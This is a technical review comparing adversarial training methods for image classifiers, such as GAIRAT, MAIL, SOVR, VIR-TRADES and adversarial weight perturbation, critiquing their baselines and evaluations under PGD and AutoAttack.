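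The 3.0-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with PGD-AT alone, above A3's 47.28%. Both groups used the same weight decay, batch size and initial learning rate. Gonçalves and colleagues didn't cut the learning rate until epoch 75 and trained until epoch 100, long enough for robust overfitting, whereas Pang and colleagues kept the best checkpoint. Pang and colleagues' PGD-AT also did slightly better than A3 on WRN-34-10 (52.19% against 51.62%). However, A3's clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 was about two points higher, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit. Training both methods with early stopping would show how much of the gain comes from reduced overfitting.

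Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they gave PGD more steps or a larger perturbation bound, and Square was weaker than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. A3 passed these checks, but its accuracy was 9.7 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. None of the tests used an attack designed for the new layer.

A simple attack of this kind could compute gradients with the rescaling switched off, or with the mask held fixed, and then test the resulting images on the full network. PGD worked better on the version with a hard mask, which passes no gradient through the mask, so the soft mask's gradients may be misleading. The mask calculation also includes random noise during training. If that noise stays on at test time, the attack should average its gradients over several runs.

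The plotted activations also had a second peak, which appeared only for adversarial images and moved close to zero after attenuation. This is evidence that A3 changed the features and that the layer works as designed. The test with rescaling switched off is more informative about cause, and it suggests that rescaling, the last step, adds little robustness. The results come from the method's inventors, who have released their code, so others can repeat the tests.

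### Removing the background from the training target

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HICAT, a method that acts on logits but aims to change which parts of an image the network relies on. HICAT builds on the earlier method UIAT, which perturbs images to lower the loss. The network becomes more confident on these "inverse" adversarial examples, and its output on them serves as a target for ordinary adversarial examples. Luo and colleagues found that the extra confidence often came with more attention to the background.

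HICAT corrects the target in several steps. A separate pretrained network produces a heat map of the image regions that matter for its prediction, and HICAT uses the map to cut out the object. The classifier then runs on the remaining background of the inverse example. If the full inverse example has logits $\check z$ and its background has logits $\check z_B$, the corrected target is

$$\check z^{*}=\check z-w\,\check z_B,\qquad w=\frac{1-g(x)}{2}$$

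where $g(x)$, between −1 and 1, is another network's estimate of whether the background helps. For example, with $\check z$ = (5, 3, 0), $\check z_B$ = (1, 3, 0) and $w$ = 0.5, the target becomes (4.5, 1.5, 0), and the first class's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.94. A KL penalty pulls the output on the adversarial example towards this target. Another term rewards the part of $\check z$ perpendicular to $\check z_B$, although a network can also increase that part simply by making all its logits larger.

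The estimate of the background does not support the word "causal". To train $g$, Luo and colleagues compare a classifier's confidence in the true class before and after removing the object. They divide the difference by its own absolute value plus a small constant, so the training label is almost always close to 1 or −1. The label is about 1 whether removing the object lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.10 or from 0.51 to 0.50. It therefore records only whether the object adds confidence, not how much, so a useless background can receive the same score as a very helpful one.

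The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in percent, on WRN-28-10. DHAT, an earlier method by the same group, always subtracts the full background logits.

| | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 82.99 | 56.25 | 50.67 |
| UIAT | 82.94 | 58.66 | 52.17 |
| DHAT | 83.95 | 60.49 | 53.10 |
| HICAT, same weight for every image | 83.51 | 60.04 | 52.99 |
| HICAT, one weight per class | 84.62 | 61.25 | 53.73 |
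| HICAT, one weight per image | 85.92 | 61.87 | 54.56 |

HICAT leads DHAT by 1.4 points under PGD-10 and 1.5 under the stronger AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is two points higher. AutoAttack is also better suited to HICAT than to A3, because HICAT uses its masks and estimator only in training and is an ordinary classifier at test time. HICAT kept its lead when Luo and colleagues ran attacks of up to 500 steps and transferred examples from other networks, but they did not design an adaptive attack.

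The baselines for HICAT share a schedule and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the main comparison leaves out PGD-AT and TRADES. On the somewhat deeper WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues' TRADES reached 53.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.04% clean accuracy. HICAT's advantage over a well-tuned TRADES may therefore be less than a percentage point in robust accuracy and larger in clean accuracy.

HICAT also uses information from outside its own training run. Its heat maps come from a robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench, whereas MART and UIAT use no helper network. Replacing the heat maps with masks from SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 56.10%. Luo and colleagues argue that better masks could remove the background more accurately, but SAM's masks also bring in information that SAM learned from its own training data.

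Heat maps show that the trained network attends more to the object when the background is misleading, which indicates a change in its behaviour. Experiments with different weights test the cause more directly. Giving each image its own weight added 1.6 points over a fixed weight, and estimators that agreed better with the training label gave slightly higher robust accuracy, from 54.05% for the worst to 54.68% for the best. A stronger control would shuffle the estimated weights among images, keeping their overall distribution but removing any connection with the backgrounds. If the gain remained, the diagnosis of each background could not be its cause. All the reported results come from the group that developed the method, so an independent run with this control would be especially useful.

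## Does giving some training examples more weight help?

HICAT gives each image its own weight when it corrects that image's target, whereas reweighting methods apply the weights to the loss. The best-known reweighting methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, give more weight to images that are easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, both score higher than PGD-AT under PGD but lower under AutoAttack.

### Why images near the boundary might deserve more weight

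*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT with an argument about capacity, or how much a network can fit. PGD-AT trains the network to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of every training image, which takes far more capacity than fitting the images alone. On CIFAR-10, networks of several sizes still made errors on adversarial training images after 100 epochs, although ordinary training can fit the clean images completely. If capacity is scarce, training should give more weight to images near the decision boundary, since an attacker can push those across most easily.

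The GAIRAT paper also uses this idea to explain robust overfitting. In its PGD-AT run, the number of training images that resisted the attack jumped when the learning rate fell at epoch 30. These images then dominated the average loss, so the images that the network still got wrong had little influence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument about limited capacity. A network that overfits its adversarial training images has enough capacity to memorise many of them, so a shortage of capacity may not be what limits its robustness on new images.

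Cross-entropy already gives hard images some extra weight, because its gradient contains the factor $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class. This factor is 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 0.7 when $p_y$ is 0.3. "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) argues that this is not enough in adversarial training, because the network learns to prevent perturbations that cause a large loss. The paper calls this the blocking effect and argues that it makes the loss a poor guide to which images matter.

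### How GAIRAT, MAIL and MART set their weights

GAIRAT measures an image's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. With at most $K$ steps, the weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The usual settings are $K$ = 10 and $\lambda$ = −1. A hard image that the attack defeats in one step has $\kappa$ = 1 and a weight of $(1+\tanh 3)/2$ = 0.998. An easy image that the attack never defeats has $\kappa$ = 10 and a weight of $(1+\tanh(-6))/2$ = 0.000006. The weight falls steeply between these extremes.

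| Steps needed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then scales the weights in each batch to average 1. If a batch of 128 images contains 28 hard images and 100 easy ones, each hard image gets a weight of about 4.6 and each easy one about 0.00003, so the easy images have almost no effect on training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. Because the distances are not very informative early in training, GAIRAT starts with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1.

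With $K$ = 10, the step count can take only 11 values, and it depends on the path the attack happens to follow. MAIL, the method in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), replaces it with a continuous measure, the gap between the true class's probability and the largest other probability on the adversarial image:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x'),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

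The setting $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and $\beta$ controls the margin around which it falls. With $\gamma$ at 10 and $\beta$ at 0, an image with a probability of 0.8 for the true class and 0.1 for its closest rival has a margin of 0.7 and a weight of 0.0009. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the margin is −0.1 and the weight is 0.73.

MART, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), puts its weight on a penalty instead of the classification loss:

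$$-\ln p_y(x')-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first two terms are the classification loss on the adversarial image and have the same weight for every image. The third is the penalty from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives the true class on the clean image. If that probability is 0.95, the penalty has a weight of 0.05. If the image is misclassified and the probability is only 0.2, the weight is 0.8. Unlike in GAIRAT, easy images keep their full classification loss.

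### GAIRAT under a rescaled attack

Hitaj and colleagues' logit-scaling test erased GAIRAT's lead under PGD-20. They also ran the test with PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
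| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Under PGD+, scaling cut GAIRAT's accuracy by 7.1 points to 43.27%, below PGD-AT's lowest score of 46.08%. Some of the drop could reflect differences between training runs, because the unscaled scores come from the original papers and the scaled GAIRAT scores from a retrained network. But the 46.08% is also a weak baseline, because it comes from PGD-AT's last checkpoint, after robust overfitting. The best checkpoint in the same experiment reached 51.28% under PGD+.

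GAIRAT's accuracy hardly fell even when the attack ran for 200 fine-grained steps, so a longer attack would not have exposed the problem. Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to subtle gradient masking and say that scaling the logits restores the gradients.

The size of the gradients can't be the whole explanation, because PGD uses only their sign. A worked example, which is not from Hitaj and colleagues, suggests that their direction matters more. Suppose a network has ten logits: 0.3 for the true class, 0.2 for the runner-up and zero for the other eight. The true class has a probability of only 0.13, so the softmax is far from saturated. Cross-entropy pushes up each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. The runner-up gets 13% of the weight on the wrong classes, barely more than the 11% that each of the others gets. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 48%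 and lowers each of the others to 6.5%. The attack now concentrates on the runner-up, which had to gain only 0.1 on the true class before scaling to change the answer.

Soft labels can create the same weakness, which arises whenever a network's logits lie close together. PGD-AT's logits are more spread out, so multiplying them by 10 probably saturates the softmax, which would explain why scaling made the attack weaker there.

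GAIRAT's inventors acknowledge that it resists PGD better than other attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to resist all of them. However, PGD-AT also trains on PGD and holds up better against other attacks. Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT on examples from a CW attack, and its accuracy under that attack still dropped. A mismatch between the training and test attacks therefore isn't enough to explain GAIRAT's weakness.

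### Weighting shrinks the margins of easy images

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause in the logit margins of adversarial training images. After PGD-AT, the margins form two clusters, with large margins for easy images and margins near zero for hard ones. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL and similar reweighting methods, the margins form a single sharp peak near zero. Reweighting reduced the margins of the easy images without producing the intended increase for the hard ones.

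GAIRAT's weighting may explain why. When the network still classifies an image correctly after most of the attack steps, GAIRAT gives that image almost no weight, so training stops increasing its margin. If the margin later shrinks and the attack succeeds sooner, the weight rises again. Training therefore keeps the margins of easy images just large enough to resist a short PGD attack, and a stronger attack can still make the network misclassify them.

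A small margin doesn't prove that an image is vulnerable, though, because vulnerability also depends on how far a perturbation can move the logits. Halving every logit would halve the margins, but it would also halve how far a perturbation can move them, leaving the network as robust as before. If no allowed perturbation can change any logit by more than 1.5, an image with a margin above 3 is safe, because the true class's logit can fall by at most 1.5 and a rival's can rise by at most 1.5.

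Kanai and colleagues therefore also used the size of the logits' gradients to estimate how far the logits could move, and counted the images whose margins were smaller than that. Most reweighted networks had more such images than the network trained with PGD-AT. The count is only an estimate, because the gradient at one point doesn't limit how far the logits can move, but networks with high counts also had low accuracy under AutoAttack.

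The 2026 experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues also casts doubt on the premise that images near the boundary matter most. Robustness fell sharply only when they weakened the training attack on the other, easier images. This evidence is indirect because they changed the attack strength, not the weights, but it suggests that easy images contribute much of a network's robustness.

### A different loss for the hard images

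Kanai and colleagues propose to keep the easy images at full weight and change the loss on the hard ones. Their one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=\ln\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the true class first, the terms of the one-vs-the-rest loss are 0.13, 1.31 and 0.69, which add up to 2.13. The cross-entropy is 0.41. Subtracting 1 from every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The one-vs-the-rest loss falls to 1.32, because it depends on how far the true logit is above zero and how far each other logit is below zero. The one-vs-the-rest loss is never smaller than the cross-entropy.

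Their theorem compares the logit margins that the two losses produce. For a loss with weight $w$, $K$ classes and a long training time $t$, the margins are approximately

$$m_{\text{CE}}\approx\ln(Kwt),\qquad m_{\text{OVR}}\approx 2\ln(wt)$$

The ratio between them tends to 2 for any fixed weights on the two losses, because the true logit rises by about $\ln(wt)$ and each rival logit falls by the same amount. Increasing the weight on cross-entropy helps much less in the long run, since doubling it adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the margin.

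The proof considers a single example whose logits start at zero and follow the gradient freely. In a real network, the examples share weights, the attack changes as the network learns, and training stops after a limited time. The time limit matters because one-vs-the-rest takes time to overtake cross-entropy with a large weight. With ten classes and $t$ = 100, the exact formulas give a margin of 6.8 for cross-entropy, 9.2 for cross-entropy with ten times the weight, and 9.1 for one-vs-the-rest. Measurements nevertheless agree fairly well with the theorem. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio of margins was 1.87 at the last epoch, and it was between 1.5 and 2 on the other datasets.

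Using the one-vs-the-rest loss on every image increases the margins most, but it also widens the gap between training and test accuracy. SOVR, the method Kanai and colleagues recommend, therefore applies this loss only to the images with the smallest margins in each batch and uses cross-entropy for the others. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy was highest when 40% of the images got the one-vs-the-rest loss.

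### Results under AutoAttack

The table shows the AutoAttack accuracy Kanai and colleagues measured, as a percentage averaged over three training runs. EWAT gives more weight to images on which the network's output is more uncertain, and TSOVR replaces the clean cross-entropy in TRADES with SOVR. The SVHN and CIFAR-100 networks are also ResNet-18s.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Clean, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
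|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 81.6 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 78.7 |
| MAIL | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 79.5 |
| MMA | 37.2 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 18.4 | 85.5 |
| MART | 46.9 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 23.9 | 78.3 |
| EWAT | 48.2 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 23.5 | 82.8 |
| SOVR | 49.4 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 24.3 | 81.9 |
| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 | 82.5 |
| TSOVR | 49.8 | 53.3 | 49.9 | 24.6 | 81.4 |

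GAIRAT scores about ten points below PGD-AT on both CIFAR-10 networks, and MAIL scores more than eight points below. Kanai and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-10, which may have been a poor guide for methods whose robustness PGD overestimates. But across their CIFAR-10 experiments and those of three other groups, GAIRAT always trails PGD-AT, by 1.6 to 16 points, and so does MAIL, by 1.1 to 8.6. All four groups were promoting rival methods, so the gaps may be exaggerated.

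SOVR beats PGD-AT by 1.4 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. The PGD-AT baselines are within about half a point of those Pang and colleagues tuned, so undertrained baselines don't explain the gain. Clean accuracy changes by less than a point in either direction. Kanai and colleagues also added SOVR to three stronger recipes, one of which used a million synthetic images, and still gained between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

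Kanai and colleagues tuned SOVR's two extra settings separately for each dataset and network, which may account for part of the gain. It is also unclear whether choosing the hard images matters. Applying the one-vs-the-rest loss to a random 40% of each batch would test this. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from using a moderate amount of this loss rather than from selecting the hard images.

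TSOVR has the highest robust accuracy in all four columns, but its clean accuracy is lower than that of TRADES in each. On the ResNet-18, it scores 1.0 point higher than TRADES under AutoAttack and 1.1 points lower on clean images. Increasing the penalty in TRADES has a similar effect, so the two methods need to be compared at equal clean accuracy.

MART's results are mixed. It scores below PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and slightly above it on CIFAR-100, both in this table and in the tests in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023). On SVHN, it scores 1.3 points higher than PGD-AT in one set of tests and 2.6 points lower in the other. MART is still used, and in 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues chose it as one of three base methods for their channel rescaling, but their experiment tested the added layer, not MART's weighting of examples.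 *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares training methods that enlarge margins, repeats the warning that a model trained on one attack's examples can overfit to that attack.

### Gentler and more principled weights

Later schemes try to keep the emphasis on hard images without discarding the easy ones. Gao and colleagues observed that the images most vulnerable to PGD are often not those most vulnerable to a CW attack, so weights based on one attack can neglect images that another would defeat. Their local reweighting moves weight between the clean and adversarial versions of the same image. With a single attack, the loss is

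$$[C-w]_+\,\ell(x)+w\,\ell(x'),\qquad w=\alpha\,(1-V)^{\beta}$$

Here $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $V$ measures how well the network resists the attack on that image. For PGD, $V$ is the probability the network gives the true class on the adversarial image. If $C$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all 1, an image with $V$ = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 on its clean version and 0.1 on its adversarial one, while an image with $V$ = 0.2 gets weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Every image keeps a total weight of 1, so none drops out. With several attacks, the method adds a weighted loss for each.

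Fakorede and colleagues combine two measures of vulnerability:

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta$$

The exponential is large when the network's confidence on the clean image is low, and the divergence is large when the attack changes the output a lot. The constant $\beta$ prevents any weight from reaching zero. Fakorede and colleagues apply the weight either to the cross-entropy of PGD-AT, which gives VIR-AT, or to the penalty in TRADES, which gives VIR-TRADES.

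Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derive the weights from an optimisation problem instead of choosing a formula by hand. Their method, DONE, trains against the worst perturbations and also against the worst choice of weights, with a penalty of strength $r$ for departing from equal weights. The worst weights have a simple form:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}}$$

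If two images have losses of 0.99 and 0.41, the harder image gets 1.8 times the weight of the easier one when $r$ = 1, and 330 times the weight when $r$ = 0.1. A very large $r$ gives every image nearly the same weight. DONE sets weights from the loss alone, which GAIRAT's inventors considered a poor measure of importance. In tests by Sow and colleagues on CIFAR-10, DONE still scored at least three points higher than GAIRAT under AutoAttack.

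The next table compares each scheme with its unweighted counterpart on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The local reweighting and VIR results are for a ResNet-18.

| | Baseline | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reweighting | PGD-AT | −0.1 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| VIR-AT | PGD-AT | +0.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| DONE, best of three versions | PGD-AT | +0.8 | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| VIR-TRADES | TRADES | −1.5 | +2.8 | +2.7 |

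Local reweighting, VIR-AT and DONE avoid the large drops in robustness seen with GAIRAT and MAIL, but their gains under PGD almost disappear under AutoAttack. VIR-AT's lead of 0.3 points is within the variation between training runs, and on the WRN-34-10 its lead is 0.04 points.

The DONE result has no error bars. DONE has three versions that differ in how they search for perturbations, and the one that uses signed steps, as PGD-AT does, scores 0.8 points below PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Results are better on two other datasets, where the best version gains 2.9 points (SVHN) and 2.0 points (STL-10, another set of photographs), but it gains nothing on a set of German traffic signs.

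Sow and colleagues also wanted to improve robustness on the classes where adversarial training works least well. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT's robust accuracy averages about 49% under PGD but can be as low as 14% for the weakest class. DONE raised accuracy on the weakest 30% of classes from 28.4% to 40.1%. They measured this large improvement with PGD, however, which overestimated DONE's overall gain by eight points. AutoAttack scores for each class would show whether the weak classes are actually more robust.

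In an ablation of VIR-AT by Fakorede and colleagues, the exponential factor alone, which emphasises images the network is unsure about, raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 2.9 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 2.4, a milder form of GAIRAT's failure. With only the divergence factor, both scores stayed within half a point of PGD-AT's.

VIR-AT also changes more than the balance between images, because its published algorithm does not scale the weights to average 1. With its CIFAR-10 settings ($\alpha$ = 7, $\gamma$ = 10, $\beta$ = 0.007), an image with a clean probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.007, and an image with 0.3 for both gets 0.11. If most weights are this small, switching them on at epoch 76 acts like a steep cut in the learning rate for the classification loss, while weight decay continues at full strength. The lower effective learning rate and the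 relatively stronger weight decay could each affect robust overfitting.

### Does weighting the TRADES penalty help?

Of these later schemes, only VIR-TRADES has a large gain on CIFAR-10 that is about the same under PGD and AutoAttack, so the gain is not explained by PGD being the weaker attack. Under AutoAttack, VIR-TRADES is also more accurate than TRADES by 1.5 points with the WRN-34-10 network, 4.4 on SVHN, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

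However, the two methods were compared at different penalty strengths. VIR-TRADES multiplies the penalty by 5 and then by a weight of at least 1.6, so every image gets a strength of at least 8. The TRADES baseline used a strength of 4 on the ResNet-18 and 6 on the WRN-34-10. On the ResNet-18, VIR-TRADES has higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than the baseline, and strengthening the penalty in TRADES has the same effect.

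The ablation has the same problem, because both of its versions drop the constant 1.6 and so change the average strength of the penalty as well as how it varies between images. With only the exponential factor as the weight, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.95% and clean accuracy was 77.95%. With only the divergence factor, they were 46.77% and 86.59%. These results look much like those of making the penalty stronger or weaker.

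Strength alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain. On the WRN-34-10, VIR-TRADES gains 1.5 points under AutoAttack and loses only 0.25 points of clean accuracy, a better trade-off than TRADES usually gives at high strengths. It also scores higher than the well-tuned TRADES of Pang and colleagues, both under AutoAttack (54.55% against 53.83%) and on clean images (84.95% against 84.04%), although Fakorede and colleagues used a slightly smaller perturbation bound and different training settings. The missing control is TRADES with one fixed strength equal to the average that VIR-TRADES applies. Any lead VIR-TRADES kept over that control would be due to how the weights differ between images.

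## How much is owed to weight averaging, flatter minima, more data and larger networks?

On a Wide ResNet, weighting the TRADES penalty separately for each image raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points. Averaging the network's weights raises it by about as much without changing the training objective, and adding training images or enlarging the network can raise it more.

### Averaging the weights

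Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network that takes no part in training. After every update of the weights $\theta$, the copy $\theta'$ moves a small part of the way towards them:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau$ = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way toward the trained network's weights at each step, so it roughly averages the last 1,000 steps. At test time, the copy replaces the trained network.

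Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured how much weight averaging and many other changes add to PGD-AT. Ten runs of their baseline, a WRN-28-10 with early stopping, averaged 50.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The test combined attacks from AutoAttack with another targeted attack. A second baseline, trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, averaged 58.41%. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy, in points, from each change made alone.

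| Change to PGD-AT | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation (also called Swish) instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Training attack of 16 steps instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| Training bound of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| WRN-46-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.44 | +2.73 |

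Without extra images, weight averaging raises robust accuracy by 0.3 points more than TRADES does, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 for TRADES. The 0.3-point lead means little, though, because Gowal and colleagues tried nine values of $\tau$ and scored each variant on the better of two runs (judged on validation images), while the baseline is an average. With this much variation between runs, taking the better of two adds about 0.1 points.

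The best $\tau$ also depends on the training data. A value of 0.999 gave the gain of 1.41 points when training used only CIFAR-10, but it caused a loss of 1.25 points when training included the extra images. With those images, 0.995 worked best.

Every run used early stopping, so averaging does more than repair an overfitted network. It may help partly by making early stopping easier. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the ordinary network's best checkpoint comes shortly after the second learning-rate cut and is easy to miss. Averaging also matters for other methods' results, since CutMix showed its benefit when combined with averaging.

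Without the extra images, PGD-AT trained with the larger bound of 9.6/255 reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 51.91% of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. A slightly stronger training attack can therefore replace the TRADES penalty when data are scarce. With the extra images, the larger bound recovered only a third of the TRADES gain.

### Attacking the weights as well as the images

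Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. The idea comes from ordinary training, where a flat minimum, one with low loss all around it, tends to generalise better than a sharp one. The loss surface for new images is slightly shifted from the one for training images, and this shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum.

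AWP adds a second attacker to the min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'_i} L(\theta+v,\,x'_i,\,y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for each layer } l$$

Suppose one set of weights has an adversarial loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.60 at the worst nearby weights, and another has a loss of 0.20 that rises to 0.30. The first is better under the PGD-AT objective, and the second is better under AWP's. AWP limits the weight perturbation $v$ relative to the norm of each layer's weights because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes.

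Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD finds adversarial images for the current network, as usual.
2. One gradient step on the weights raises the loss on the whole batch of adversarial images. This gives $v$, which the method scales to the allowed size.
3. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss at $\theta+v$ and takes its usual step.
4. The method subtracts $v$ again.

The update of $\theta$ is ordinary except that its gradient comes from a nearby point with higher loss. With $\gamma$ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by at most 0.1. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

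The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The first three methods use WRN-34-10, and the last two use WRN-28-10 and extra data. RST (robust self-training) is TRADES with unlabelled images.

| Base method | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 | −0.50 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 | +0.71 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 | +0.26 |
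| Pre-training on ImageNet | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 | +0.44 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 | −1.44 |

AWP improves every base method under a strong test, which few new objectives do. But its reported gain on TRADES is probably too large. The baseline's 53.08% matches the AutoAttack score of the network that Zhang and colleagues released, which was trained with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the AWP network used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Against the TRADES network that Pang and colleagues trained at the higher value, AWP leads by 2.3 points, with clean accuracy 1.3 points higher. That is still more than TRADES itself adds to PGD-AT. Wu and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint for each attack separately, which slightly raises every score.

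Much of AWP's benefit comes from reducing robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 from 20.82% to 30.28% at the last checkpoint, but only from 27.22% to 30.71% at the best checkpoint. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the gain mainly to suppressing overfitting. The 3.5-point gain at the best checkpoint can still be real, because a network that overfits later can keep learning for longer.

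Wu and colleagues justify adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) with a bound on the error for new images that includes the average rise in loss when the weights are changed at random. AWP minimises the worst rise, which is at least as large as the average. But when they trained with random perturbations instead, small ones had no effect and large ones lowered robustness. Reducing the average rise should help according to the bound, so the bound doesn't explain why only adversarial perturbations did.

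### Does flatness explain the gains?

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness across many methods. For average-case flatness, they added random noise to the weights, up to half of each layer's norm, and averaged the rise in adversarial loss over ten random directions. For worst-case flatness, they searched for the most damaging change to the weights within a far smaller limit, 0.075% of each layer's norm. In both cases, they recomputed the adversarial images for the altered network. Reusing the old images, as earlier studies had done, makes the loss surface look too flat.

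Across all their networks, average-case flatness and adversarial loss correlated at 0.85, and flatter networks were more robust. The correlation was 0.54 for worst-case flatness, which AWP targets. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with AutoAttack accuracy in percent. The flatness columns give the rise in loss, measured at the end of training, so a lower number means a flatter minimum. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that looks for flat regions.

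| Method | Accuracy, end of training | Accuracy, early stopping | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

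The correlation between flatness and robustness comes mostly from networks trained to the end, many of which had overfitted. Stutz and colleagues found that the minimum gets sharper as a run overfits, so any method that reduces overfitting will produce both flatter minima and more robust networks, whether or not one causes the other. With early stopping, AWP's lead over PGD-AT falls from 8.5 points to 1.0, and TRADES's lead falls from 6.1 to 1.2. Each score is based on 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points.

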